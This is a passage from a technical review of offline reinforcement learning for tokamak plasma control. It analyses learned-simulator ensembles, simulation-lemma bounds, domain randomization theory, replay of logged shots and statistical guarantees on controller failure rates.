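where $a$ is either 1.1 or −1.1 and the aim is to bring $x$ to zero. Left alone, $x$ grows by 10% a step, and in the second case it also changes sign each time. A command proportional to the present state, $u_t = k x_t$, works only if $a + k$ lies between −1 and 1, and no $k$ achieves that for both systems. The command $u_t = -0.21\,x_{t-1}$ stabilises both. Over two uncontrolled steps the state is multiplied by $a^2 = 1.21$ in either system, so it keeps its sign, and subtracting a fraction of the state one step back always opposes the growth. Per-step sampling of $a$ would give a policy no reason to learn this trick.

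Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that policies trained on logs should generally keep the ability to remember, try uncertain actions and correct themselves. Whether that suits an expensive machine depends on how much harm a bad trial does. In the bandit, a bad trial loses half a point on average. On a tokamak it may end the shot, and the average objective accounts for this only if some ensemble members predict it. The rotation policy of Sonker and colleagues has little capacity for such trials anyway, because its present settings are its only record of the past.

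### How accurate a simulator has to be

All of this assumes that some member behaves like the real machine. The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, bounds the damage when it is only close. Closeness here means *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and the real system assign to any set of next states. Suppose this distance is at most $e$ wherever the policy goes, and each reward lies between 0 and $r_{\max}$ and is known exactly. Then the policy's score in the simulator differs from its real score by at most

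$$\frac{\gamma\, r_{\max}\, e}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

To see why, suppose the simulator and the machine run side by side from the same state. If the simulator's error is at most $e$, their random outcomes can be paired so that both move to the same next state with probability at least $1-e$. After $t$ steps they have diverged with probability at most $te$, and after that their rewards may differ by up to $r_{\max}$ at each step. Summing $\gamma^t\, t\, e\, r_{\max}$ over all steps gives the formula.

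With $\gamma = 0.99$, $e = 0.01$ and $r_{\max} = 1$, the bound is $0.99 \times 0.01 / 0.0001 = 99$. The highest possible score is 100, so the bound guarantees almost nothing even when the simulator's probabilities are never off by more than one percentage point.

Part of the problem is the crude step in the argument, since $te$ exceeds 1 after 100 steps and a probability cannot. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use $1-(1-e)^t$ instead and obtain

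$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-e)}$$

for rewards between 0 and 1. This comes to 49.7 in the example, in line with the margin of almost 50 that Bhamidipaty and colleagues' formula gave earlier. Lobel and Parr also prove that nobody can improve on it, by constructing two systems that differ by exactly this much. A control version of their construction is a simulator that misses a 1% chance per step of losing the plasma. The simulator predicts a score of 100 and the machine delivers about 50. Only 13% of real 200-step shots would reach the end.

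Choosing a policy by its simulated score doubles the possible loss, because the score can be too high for the chosen policy and too low for a better one. The bound on that loss is 99.5 out of 100. Reducing the bound for a single policy to 5 points would require an $e$ of about 0.0005.

Even $e = 0.01$ is a strict requirement when the state consists of continuous measurements, and few simulators fitted to noisy logs meet it. If the simulator and the machine both draw the next value from normal distributions with the same standard deviation, a mean prediction that is off by 2.5% of that standard deviation produces a total variation distance of 0.01.

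Ni and colleagues prove a version of the bound that covers policies with memory and needs only the average error over the states and actions that the policy visits in the simulator. Engineers cannot measure that error either, because the log records real outcomes only for the actions operators took. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes another version, which uses the error on the logged data and adds a term for how far the policy departs from the one that collected the data. The survey says many methods simulate fewer than ten steps at a time because these bounds grow with the square of the horizon.

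An ensemble loosens this requirement somewhat, because only one member has to be close to the real machine. The policy's score on the machine is then at least its lowest score on any member, minus the bound. With a bound near 50 on a 100-point scale, this minimum is still too low to be useful.

### How far feedback reaches beyond the ensemble

The lemma ignores the fact that a controller can correct errors as they appear. A one-number example shows how much this helps. A plant follows

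$$x' = x + b\,u,$$

where $x$ is the deviation from a target, $u$ is the command and $b$ is the strength of the machine's response. An ensemble has three members, with $b$ equal to 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. If the policy is $u = -kx$, the next deviation is $(1 - bk)\,x$. The average of $(1-bk)^2$ over the members is smallest when $k$ equals the average of $b$ divided by the average of $b^2$, or $1/1.0267 = 0.974$. The worst-case objective gives $k = 1$, which leaves at most 20% of the deviation in any member.

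A policy with memory can do better still, because after one step it can calculate $b$ from the response, pick the closest member and use that member's ideal gain, $1/b$. The table gives the factor by which each policy multiplies the deviation at every step once the policy with memory has identified a member. The deviation shrinks to zero if the factor lies between −1 and 1.

| True $b$ | Average objective ($k=0.974$) | Worst-case objective ($k=1$) | Closest member |
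|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | −0.17 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.46 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 2.2 | −1.14 | −1.20 | −0.83 |
| −0.5 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.63 |

Every policy still settles when the true $b$ is 1.5, well outside the ensemble. At 2.2, the two fixed-gain policies overshoot further at each step and diverge, while the policy with memory barely avoids diverging. If the response has the opposite sign to what all members predict, every policy diverges. The policy with memory diverges fastest because its estimate matches the weakest member, so it applies larger corrections.

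Feedback therefore lets a policy tolerate some values of $b$ outside the ensemble. The average policy tolerates values up to $b = 2/0.974$, or about 2.05. Calculating this limit requires the equation of the plant, because good scores in the three members, at 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, are not enough to determine whether the limit is just above 1.2 or much higher.

Adding a fourth member at $b = 2.2$ lowers the gain that performs best on average to 0.66, and the policy then tolerates any $b$ up to about 3. But on a machine with $b = 1$, 34% of the deviation remains after each step, instead of 3%. If the ensemble has just two members, with $b = 1$ and $b = -1$, the best fixed gain is zero and the policy does nothing. A policy with memory could give one small push, observe which way $x$ moves, and control either machine.

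### Errors that all members share

In this example the members differ in the one quantity that matters. Errors that all members share, which disagreement cannot reveal, have several causes.

One reason ensemble members share errors is that they learn from the same data. Bootstrapping gives each member a different selection of records, but a sensor that reads 5% low does so in every selection. Missing variables have the same effect. If the response to the beams depends on the condition of the vessel wall and no sensor records it, every member learns the response for the average wall condition in the log.

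Shared design is another cause. Sonker and colleagues note that their simulator has no actuator delays or lags, so the effect of a command appears at once. Suppose the plant in the last example has such a delay, and each command takes effect one step late:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + b\,u_{t-1}.$$

With the same policy, the deviation now dies out only if $0.974\,b$ is below 1. At $b = 1.0$, the central value in the ensemble, $x$ oscillates and takes about 50 steps to halve. At $b = 1.2$, the exact value in one member, the oscillation grows by 8% a step. Sampling more values of $b$ would not have exposed the problem.

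The survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) reports that in a 2018 project on four-legged robots, varying the simulator's dynamics was not enough for transfer to hardware. The engineers first had to improve their model of the actuators, and then randomized only the uncertainty that remained.

Shared errors are hardest to notice when an operator or controller was reacting to the state while the log was recorded. Control engineers call this the *closed-loop identification* problem. Suppose the real plant is $x' = x + u$ and the operators always applied $u = -0.5x$. Every record in the log then satisfies $x' = 0.5x$, so a simulator of the form $x' = ax + bu$ fits the log perfectly whenever $a - 0.5b = 0.5$. The true values, $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, meet this condition. So do $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0$, where commands have no effect, and $a = 0$ and $b = -1$, where commands have the opposite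 of their real effect.

If this linear model starts at zero and is trained by small corrections, the usual way to train a network, it reaches the perfect fit nearest to zero, which is $a = 0.4$ and $b = -0.2$. Every resample of the log gives the same answer, so members that start at zero agree completely, and they are all wrong about the direction of the response. The best policy in these members is $u = 2x$, which brings $x$ to zero in one step, but on the real plant it triples $x$ at every step. Members that start from widely scattered values would disagree about $b$, and that disagreement would be a warning.

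Logs from real machines are less extreme, because operators also vary their commands for reasons unrelated to the state. Only these independent variations carry information about the response. If their standard deviation is a tenth of the command's total standard deviation, the log must be about 100 times as long to estimate $b$ as precisely as if all the commands had been chosen independently of the state.

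A longer log does not help when operators react to something the log doesn't record. Suppose each unit of beam command raises the plasma's next rotation by 1, each unit of an unrecorded drag lowers it by 2, and operators add one unit of command for every unit of drag. In the log, each extra unit of command comes with a fall of 1 in rotation, so every model in the ensemble learns that the beams slow the plasma. DIII-D's logs may contain some of this bias, since controllers have traditionally regulated the average rotation by adjusting the beams' power and torque, according to Sonker and colleagues.

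### Whether the truth lies within the span of the members

Sonker and colleagues assume that their 25 members span the true dynamics, which is very unlikely to be literally true. Each member maps 37 numbers, for state and commands, to 25 predicted ones. Even a linear map of this kind has $37 \times 25 = 925$ coefficients, while weighted averages of 25 members can vary in only 24 independent directions. The true dynamics will almost certainly differ from every such average, so the useful question is whether any average is close enough.

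A policy that is stable in two members of the set can still be unstable on a real machine that lies exactly between them. Suppose that, under a given policy, two quantities $x$ and $y$ update at each step as $x' = 2.2y,\ y' = 0$ in one member and $x' = 0,\ y' = 2.2x$ in another. In both, any disturbance vanishes within two steps. If the real machine is the exact average of the two, then $x' = 1.1y$ and $y' = 1.1x$, and disturbances can grow by 10% a step. Training on weighted averages of networks, as Char and colleagues did in 2023, exposes the policy to some of these intermediate machines.

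Engineers can test the weaker claim that measurements held back from fitting fall inside the range of the members' predictions as often as they should. The 2023 simulators of Char and colleagues did badly on this test for the newest shots, but passing it would not have proved the stronger claim. In the closed-loop example, the wrong simulator predicts every held-back record perfectly because the same operators produced both those records and the data used for fitting.

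### What the theorems on domain randomization assume

Domain randomization has the same mathematical form as training on an ensemble. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) gives the main theory, a bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best policy for the real system. It assumes that the real system is one of $M$ simulators, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that training finds the policy with memory that performs best on average across the simulators. It also assumes that for any two states, some policy can get from one to the other within an expected $D$ steps.

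Under these conditions, with episodes of $H$ steps and rewards of at most 1, the shortfall is at most a constant times

$$D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}.$$

The shortfall per step therefore shrinks as episodes get longer, but only if the policy has memory and is trained with randomization. The proof compares the trained policy with one that learns by trial how to act in the real system. The trained policy does at least as well on average across the simulators, and its shortfall in any one simulator is at most $M$ times its average shortfall, as in the 25-member example above. If every pair of simulators differs clearly in at least one situation, the policy can identify the real one early, and the shortfall grows only with powers of the logarithm of $H$.

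For a tokamak, the formula gives only a weak guarantee. With $M = 25$, $H = 200$, and both $D$ and the unstated constant set to 1, it gives about 5,200, although the shortfall can never exceed 200. The value drops below $H$ only for episodes of about 240,000 steps, or more than an hour of plasma at 20 milliseconds a step. With two simulators and 200 steps, it is 98. The result explains why the method can work, but it does not guarantee that a particular controller will.

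Such machines also violate the assumption that any state can be reached from any other, because a plasma lost in the middle of a shot does not come back. Chen and colleagues prove that without this assumption the shortfall can grow in proportion to $H$. Trying an action to see what happens is then unsafe, because it can lead to a state from which the system cannot recover.

When the simulators form a continuous family, the chance of drawing one that exactly matches the real system is zero. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that similar simulators give the policy similar scores near the real system, and their bound divides by the probability of drawing a simulator close to it. If only one draw in a thousand is close to the real system, the main term of the bound is a thousand times larger than if every draw were. Very wide randomization may include the real system but give it too little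 weight to influence the policy.

Newer work on linear systems examines whether training finds the best average policy. In *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove that gradual improvement reaches the best fixed gain for the sampled systems if those systems are similar enough. Their 2026 paper, the source of the example with $a = \pm 1.1$, extends this to policies that remember a fixed number of past states. The new proof still requires the systems to be similar, although memory helps most when they are far apart. They acknowledge that this condition may be stricter than necessary. The proof also requires a starting policy that stabilises every sampled system and has an average cost no more than eight times the lowest possible, and the paper gives a method for finding one by lengthening the memory in stages.

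*Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) gives an algorithm that keeps every sampled system stable and lowers the average cost at each step. Under a further condition on the shape of the cost, it converges to the best policy. These results cover only the sampled systems, and the deep networks and PPO updates used for tokamaks have no comparable guarantee even for the systems they are trained on.

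Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, study how engineers fit the distribution of simulator parameters to a log before training. They prove that the fitted distribution converges to a single point, the true parameters, as the log grows. The proof requires that the true system belongs to the family of simulators, and that no other distribution of parameters reproduces the true behaviour in the situations the log contains. The log of the operators who always applied $u = -0.5x$ violates the second requirement. The true plant, the plant that ignores commands and the plant that responds backwards all reproduce that log exactly, so no amount of such data could distinguish them.

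## What theory says about training on replayed historical runs

An ensemble of learned simulators varies how the machine responds to commands, while replaying historical runs varies the machine's starting state, the settings that the policy does not control and any disturbances recorded in the log.

### What replay adds to an ensemble

An engineer cannot learn which circumstances occur together by fitting more ensemble members. Simulating a DIII-D shot requires 25 numbers for the starting plasma and eight settings. Drawing each number separately from its historical range would often produce plasmas that cannot exist, such as one with high stored energy but low density and low temperature. Even if each of the 33 numbers could only be high or low, there would be 8.6 billion combinations, and 18,000 logged shots can start from at most 18,000 of them. Replay uses only combinations that the machine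 has produced.

Replay can also preserve the order of events. In *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs*, Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues (2022) replay a whole recorded sequence at a time rather than drawing each step separately, because later values may depend on earlier ones. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) describes a similar practice in predictive control, where each sample is a whole trajectory of disturbances over the planning horizon.

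Training for the tokamak controllers replays less of each historical run than this. Each episode reuses the run's starting state and settings, but its disturbances are drawn at random from the ensemble member. Engineers could estimate the disturbances in the historical run by subtracting a member's predictions from the recorded states, but the difference would also include the member's own errors.

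### The exogeneity condition

Replay is valid if the replayed quantity would have been the same under the new policy. Sinclair and colleagues build this into their definition of a decision process with *exogenous inputs*. They split the state into a part $x_t$ that the policy affects and an input $\xi_t$ that evolves independently of the policy's actions:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t, \xi_t).$$

If $J(\pi;\xi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ when the inputs follow the sequence $\xi$, then

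$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[J(\pi;\xi)\big].$$

The average over logged sequences therefore estimates the score of any policy, even one that acts very differently from the operators who produced the log. This removes distributional shift, the central difficulty of offline reinforcement learning.

Sinclair and colleagues give the example of a sailor who must choose between two routes before the wind is clear. With an east wind, which has a probability of 49%, the first route takes 100 units of time and the second takes 1. With a west wind, the first takes 50 and the second takes 51. The second route is better on average, taking 26.5 units compared with 74.5 for the first. Because the choice of route does not change the wind, the sailor can find this out from a log of trips on the first route alone, provided that the log records the wind and the sailor can calculate how long each route takes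 in each wind.

The example assumes that the input is independent of the actions and that the function $f$ is known. On a tokamak, $f$ is a learned simulator, so replay is subject to its errors. Whether the first assumption holds depends on which quantities the engineer replays. It holds for the toroidal magnetic field if operators fix the field before the shot, but not for the replayed shape numbers. One of these is the position of the magnetic axis, which moves outward as the plasma's pressure rises.

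### How replayed gas commands mislead a policy

*Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes DIII-D tasks in which the policy sets the beams, the microwave heating and the toroidal field, while every other command, including gas, repeats the log. According to the same description, a lower-level control module manages the targets for density and shape. If that module holds the density by adjusting the gas, replay goes wrong in four steps:

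1. In the logged shot, the module injects whatever gas keeps the density on target.
2. In simulation, the new policy applies more microwave heating than the operators did. This tends to lower the density, which speeds up the rotation.
3. On the real machine, the module would respond to the lower density by adding gas, which would undo much of the change.
4. In simulation the gas follows the log, so the density stays low, the rotation stays high, and training credits the heating with the whole gain.

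A small calculation shows how large the error can be. Let $d$ be the density's departure from its logged value, $h$ the extra heating and $g$ the extra gas, with

$$d' = 0.9\,d - h + g.$$

With replayed gas, $g$ is zero and $d$ settles at $-10h$. If the real module responds with $g = -0.4\,d$, then $d$ settles at $-2h$, so replay overstates the effect of heating fivefold. If the module also corrects lasting offsets, as a PID controller does, the real effect fades to zero.

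Replayed feedback commands distort the simulation even when the policy changes nothing. The module's gas commands corrected the random disturbances of the logged shot, but the simulated shot has different ones. Suppose the density follows $d' = 0.9\,d + g + w$, where $w$ is fresh noise, and the module again applies $g = -0.4\,d$. If a simulator replays the logged gas and draws its own noise, the simulated density eventually scatters about 2.5 times as widely as the real density. That is more scatter than with constant gas, which would give about twice the real scatter.

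One remedy is to let the policy control the gas, as Sonker and colleagues did, though the shape numbers they replayed still violate the condition. Another is to replay the cause instead of the reaction, which in this example means replaying the density target and simulating the module that tracks it. An operator who adjusts settings during a shot is harder to simulate, because nobody has written the operator's rule in code.

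*CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) takes the second approach for video streaming, where engineers test new algorithms on recorded download speeds. These speeds depend partly on the algorithm's choices, but the network's underlying capacity does not, so the method infers the capacity and simulates the speed from it. It needs logs from a randomised trial, in which each user was assigned an algorithm at random. Tokamak logs don't meet this requirement because operators don't choose their commands at random.

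### Runs missing from the log

Even if every replayed quantity is exogenous, the replayed runs must resemble future runs, but engineers usually clean logs before using them. For their benchmark, Bao and colleagues kept only the flat-top phase of the 18,000 DIII-D shots and removed outliers, which left 5,882 shots, about a third.

Leaving out the ramp-up matters only if the controller runs before the ramp-up ends. In *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, Sonker, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that the internal memory of their learned simulators differed clearly between ramp-up and flat top. In simulation, a rotation policy without access to this memory tracked its target poorly at the start of the shot.

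Removing outliers is riskier, since an odd reading may come from a faulty sensor or from a real problem in the plasma. Suppose 100 of 1,000 shots suffer a burst of impurities, operators lose the plasma in 80 of these, and an engineer drops the lost shots from the log. Of the 920 that remain, 20 contain a burst. A policy that fails in every burst will fail in 2.2% of replayed runs and in 10% of real ones. Dropping the hard runs always makes the failure rate in replay too low.

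### Drift

Even a complete log may describe the machine as it was in the past. Sonker and colleagues modelled their first rotation experiment on shot 161409 and ran the policy in shot 203022, more than 41,000 shot numbers later.

Upgrades made during the period the logs cover change the machine's response, which is a problem for the ensemble. They also change which conditions arise. After a beam upgrade, for example, shots may reach starting states that appear in no logged shot. Replaying only recent runs reduces this mismatch but leaves fewer runs for training and testing.

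### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose an engineer holds back $n$ runs from training and the policy then succeeds on all of them. If the runs are independent draws from the same distribution as future runs, and the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ successes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Held-out runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
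|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For large $n$ the bound is close to $3/n$. Tests on a real tokamak fall at the top of the table, where $n$ is small. Sonker, Hu and colleagues ran their newer controllers in two shots, one for rotation and one for temperature, and describe the shots as demonstrations, not statistical evidence. Even if the single shot for a task succeeds, the upper bound on the failure probability for that task is 95%.

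The formula also requires that the held-out runs were not used to choose the policy. If an engineer tests 20 candidates on the same 30 runs and picks one that never failed, a standard correction divides the 5% by 20, which raises the bound from 9.5% to 18%. In 2023, Char and colleagues used their held-out shots to choose between candidate policies.

### Why more simulated episodes do not help

Simulated episodes take little compute, so researchers repeat each held-out run many times with different random noise. Sonker, Hu and colleagues tested on 43 shots with 30 repeats each, or 1,290 episodes. They measured tracking error, but if they had scored each episode as pass or fail and all had passed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 6.7%, using $n = 43$. Using $n = 1{,}290$ would wrongly give 0.2%, because the repeats reuse the same 43 shots.

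To see why, suppose that one run in ten has a condition that makes the policy fail whatever the noise. An engineer who tests on five runs with 1,000 noise seeds each has a 59% chance ($0.9^5$) of picking five runs without the condition. All 5,000 episodes then succeed, although the true failure rate is 10%. For an average score over $n$ runs with $m$ repeats each, the variance of the estimate is

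$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{nm},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}^2$ is the variance between runs and $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ the variance between repeats of one run. More repeats shrink only the second term. Drawing more ensemble members has the same limit, because each one replays the same circumstances.

The effective $n$ can be even smaller than the number of shots. In their first study, Sonker and colleagues compared algorithms on three shots with ten seeds each, and all three shots came from one session with nearly identical settings. Bao and colleagues used 300 test shots, but drew them at random from the same pool as the training shots. The training set may therefore contain similar shots from the same session as a test shot, so success on that test shot is weak evidence about performance in a new kind of experiment. Holding out whole sessions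 would make the test harder and more informative.

There is a more basic limit. A test inside a learned simulator bounds the failure rate in that simulator. For the real machine,

$$P(\text{real failure}) \le P(\text{simulated failure}) + P(\text{simulated success, real failure}),$$

and only real runs carry information about the last term. Suppose a policy succeeds in 300 independent simulated runs and five real ones. The simulated runs bound the first term at 1%, and the real runs bound the second at 45%, for a total of 46%. The five real successes alone would have given 45%.

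Sonker, Hu and colleagues give an example of how much a result can depend on the simulator. They ran the same test shots in two simulators, one built from recurrent networks like those used in training and the other from a transformer. On rotation, a simple policy without memory came last of five in the recurrent simulator but second in the transformer simulator. A policy that also received the time since the start of the shot beat it by about 68 points of reward in the recurrent simulator and lost to it by about 46 in the transformer simulator. Both gaps are more than twice their standard errors. The study's proposed policy came first in both simulators.

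### Guarantees from the training runs themselves

When there are few runs, holding some back for testing leaves even fewer for designing the policy. Several bodies of theory instead give a guarantee from the same runs the engineer used for the design.

For processes with exogenous inputs, Sinclair and colleagues bound how far a policy trained on $N$ replayed sequences falls short of the best one. Their method, *hindsight learning*, scores each action by the best total reward that could follow it if the rest of the sequence were known in advance. With $T$ steps per run, rewards between 0 and 1, and $|\Pi|$ candidate policies, the shortfall is with probability $1-\delta$ at most

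$$2T\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}}$$

plus a *hindsight bias*, which arises because the real policy cannot see the future, and a term that vanishes as training continues. With 1,000 candidate policies and 95% confidence, the first term is about 7% of the maximum reward for 18,000 sequences and 53% for 300. The number of steps in a run does not count towards $N$.

Sinclair and colleagues tested the method on assigning virtual machines to servers in a cloud data centre, a problem that nearly meets both assumptions. Placing one machine does not directly affect later requests, and the effect of a placement is easy to calculate. On replayed requests from five real server clusters, hindsight learning used fewer servers on average than the provider's existing rule in all five, though the gain was negligible in one. Ordinary reinforcement learning did worse than the rule in four of the clusters.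 Valid replay allows a policy to be scored correctly, but training can still fail because the requests vary so much.

The *scenario approach*, which control theorists have developed since the mid-2000s, covers designs that must satisfy a requirement in every sampled run. Suppose a design has $d$ adjustable numbers, and an engineer picks the cheapest design that meets the requirement in $N$ independent runs, called scenarios. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, prove that the probability of ending up with a design that fails in more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of future runs is at most

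$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

The result holds for any distribution of runs, but only if the problem is convex, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable and every local minimum of the cost function is a global minimum. With $d=1$, the sum reduces to $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, the same expression as for no failures on held-out runs. Each additional adjustable parameter weakens the guarantee. With 300 runs and 95% confidence, the bound on the failure rate is 1% for one parameter, about 5% for ten and about 38% for 100. For a neural network with more weights than there are runs, the formula gives no guarantee.

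Later work relaxes these limits. *A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (2014) extends the guarantees to a class of non-convex problems. *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2026) uses a general version of the guarantees that replaces $d$ with the *complexity*, the size of the smallest subset of the runs that would have led to the same design. If ten of 300 runs determine the design, the failure rate is at most about 7% with 95% confidence. *Scen-Opt* (Wooding, Garatti and colleagues, 2026) provides open-source software that computes such bounds for convex problems.

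The general version still requires that the design stay the same when a run it already handles is added. Training a policy on its average score, as the tokamak teams do, breaks this rule because every extra run shifts the average and therefore the policy.

*PAC-Bayes* bounds suit neural networks better, since they need neither convexity nor a small number of weights. In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018) apply them to robots. Training produces a probability distribution $P$ over policies, and the engineer must fix a reference distribution $P_0$ before seeing the data. If the cost of a run lies between 0 and 1, then with probability $1-\delta$ over the draw of $N$ training environments,

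$$C_{\text{true}}(P) \le C_{\text{train}}(P) + \sqrt{\frac{D(P\,\|\,P_0) + \log(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

Here $C$ is the average cost and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far training has moved the policies from the reference. With 1,000 environments and 95% confidence, the second term is 0.06 if $D$ is 0 and 0.12 if $D$ is 20.

The bound assumes that the environments are independent draws from one distribution, that they are external to the robot, like wind or obstacles, and that the engineer can compute the cost of any policy in each one. Because $P$ is a distribution over policies, the engineer estimates the training cost by sampling many policies from it. Sampling more policies makes that estimate more precise but does not change the second term, which depends on $N$.

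Majumdar and colleagues trained a small drone to avoid obstacles in 1,000 simulated environments and obtained a guarantee that it would cross at least 88.6% of new ones without a collision. The real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 tests. The guarantee covers only the simulated drone. The real flights are consistent with it, but also with a failure rate as high as 28%.

Majumdar and colleagues also extend the bound to drift, assuming a limit $B$ on the divergence between the new distribution of environments and the old one. For a policy with a cost of 1 for failure and 0 for success, the simplest form of their result is

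$$C_{\text{new}} \le B + \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[e^{\,C-1}\big].$$

Because $e^{-1}$ is 0.37, this bound stays above 37% even if the policy never fails and nothing has drifted. The divergence between the old and new failure rates cannot exceed $B$, which gives a tighter bound. If the old failure rate is 1% and $B$ is 0.1, the new rate can reach 8%. $B$ is 0.1 when a single normally distributed condition shifts by 0.45 of its standard deviation. Estimating $B$ requires runs from the upgraded machine.

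## Experiments in which the true system is known

Testing a tokamak controller on the real machine uses up shots, so many researchers substitute a physics simulator for the machine. They fit neural networks to logged data from the physics simulator, train a policy in the networks, and then test the policy in the physics simulator, where a thousand runs take few resources.

In these experiments, the policy is tested on the same system that produced the log. That system has no broken sensors or ageing parts, so drift, one of the main reasons to doubt a tokamak controller, cannot occur. A method that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work on real hardware, but one that succeeds has not been tested on a machine that changes over time.

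Most of the test systems are robots in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator. They include the one-legged hopper and the two-legged half-cheetah and walker. The reward is mainly for moving forward.

### One learned simulator against several

In 2018, Kurutach and colleagues observed model exploitation when they trained a policy for a swimming robot in a single learned simulator. In each round of training, the reward predicted by the learned simulator rose while the reward in the physics simulator fell. When they trained policies on ensembles of 5, 10 and 20 learned simulators instead, the reward in the physics simulator improved with each increase in ensemble size. The gains were largest for the half-cheetah and for a four-legged robot called the ant, whose motion is harder to learn. All members of an ensemble learned from the same records and differed only in their random starting weights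 and the order in which they saw the data.

More members help because each member's individual errors have less effect on the average reward. Suppose that an odd movement earns 100 points more than normal running in one member, because of an error, and 10 points less in all the others. With five members, the movement gains 12 points on average, so training favors it. With 20 members, it loses 4.5 points on average, so training discourages it. This works only for errors that the members make independently. If every member shares the error, the movement gains 100 points on average, however many members there are.

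Kurutach and colleagues also used the ensemble to decide when to stop training. After every five updates, they scored the policy separately in each member and ended the round soon after it stopped improving in at least 70% of them.

In their comparison of sampling schemes with five ensemble members, per-step sampling was the most reliable across the robots, which is evidence against per-episode sampling. Using the mean or median prediction let the policy overfit, and performance on the half-cheetah declined late in training. When one member was kept for the whole episode, the policy could also overfit to one or more members.

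This may be because, with per-episode sampling, the odd movement works from start to finish in the fifth of episodes that use the faulty member. With per-step sampling, that member supplies only a fifth of the steps in any episode, so a movement that needs several steps in a row rarely works. However, the policies had no memory, so they could not work out which member they faced, and teaching a policy to do that is a large part of the reason for per-episode sampling. The result is a warning about small ensembles and memoryless policies, but it does not show which scheme suits a policy with memory.

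Chua and colleagues tested what makes an ensemble perform well in PETS, their method that plans actions instead of training a policy. They compared networks that predict a spread of next states with networks that predict a single value, alone and in ensembles. Ensembles of networks that predict a spread did best on every task but the simplest. A single network that predicts a spread came second, an ensemble of single-value networks third, and one single-value network last. Modelling the randomness therefore mattered at least as much as having several members. Five members were enough in all their experiments.

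Both methods collected new data during training, whereas offline training uses a fixed log. Kurutach and colleagues ran each new policy in the physics simulator, usually for 3,000 steps, and refitted the ensemble members to the enlarged dataset. Chua and colleagues refitted theirs after every trial. Running a policy that exploited a model error therefore produced the data that corrected it, while in offline training the error would remain.

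### Penalties for uncertain predictions

For fixed logs, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, proposed the uncertainty penalty that many later methods use. Let $u(s,a)$ be an upper limit on the simulator's error for action $a$ in state $s$, measured as total variation distance. The policy trains on the reduced reward

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a).$$

For a large enough $\lambda$, a policy's simulated score under the reduced reward is provably never higher than its real score under the original reward. Training on the reduced reward therefore raises a guaranteed minimum on the real score.

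If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the $\lambda$ in the proof is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 99 for $\gamma = 0.99$. A simulator error of one percentage point then gives a penalty of 0.99 per step, almost the maximum reward. The guarantee is as loose as the simulation lemma, for the same reason.

The true $u$ is unknown in practice, so Yu and colleagues substituted the largest standard deviation that any member predicts for the next state, and they tuned $\lambda$. Strictly speaking, this substitute measures the members' estimates of aleatoric uncertainty, not their disagreement, and they acknowledge that it has no theoretical guarantee.

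"MOPO: Model-based Offline Policy Optimization" tests its method on D4RL, a public collection of logs from simulated systems. The policies that produced these logs range from random to expert, and scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. Over 12 logs, MOPO averaged 37 and MBPO, the method it extends with a penalty, averaged 24. MOPO scored higher on 11 of the 12.

Results were weaker when the logged behaviour varied little. On a hopper log that mixes expert runs with those of a weaker policy, copying the logged actions scored 112, against 56 for MBPO and 24 for MOPO. On logs from a single half-trained policy, methods that stay close to the logged actions often beat MOPO. Yu and colleagues suspect that the actions in these logs vary too little to fit a good simulator. The actions in tokamak operators' logs can also vary too little.

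A policy trained on a varied log can score much higher than any run in the log. Yu and colleagues took the full training history of a running half-cheetah and changed the reward so that it also rewarded jumping. Under the new reward, the best logged run scored 1,809, MBPO scored 2,971, and MOPO scored 4,017.

### How well an ensemble's uncertainty tracks its errors

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared several uncertainty estimates with the ensemble's actual errors in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They could measure these errors because a physics simulator supplies the true next state. They ran two tests under changed conditions. In the first, they fitted the ensemble to a log from one policy and evaluated it on logs from other policies. In the second, they trained policies without a penalty and chose the five whose simulated scores were most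 inflated. They then loaded the states and actions from those policies' simulated runs into the physics simulator to find the true next states.

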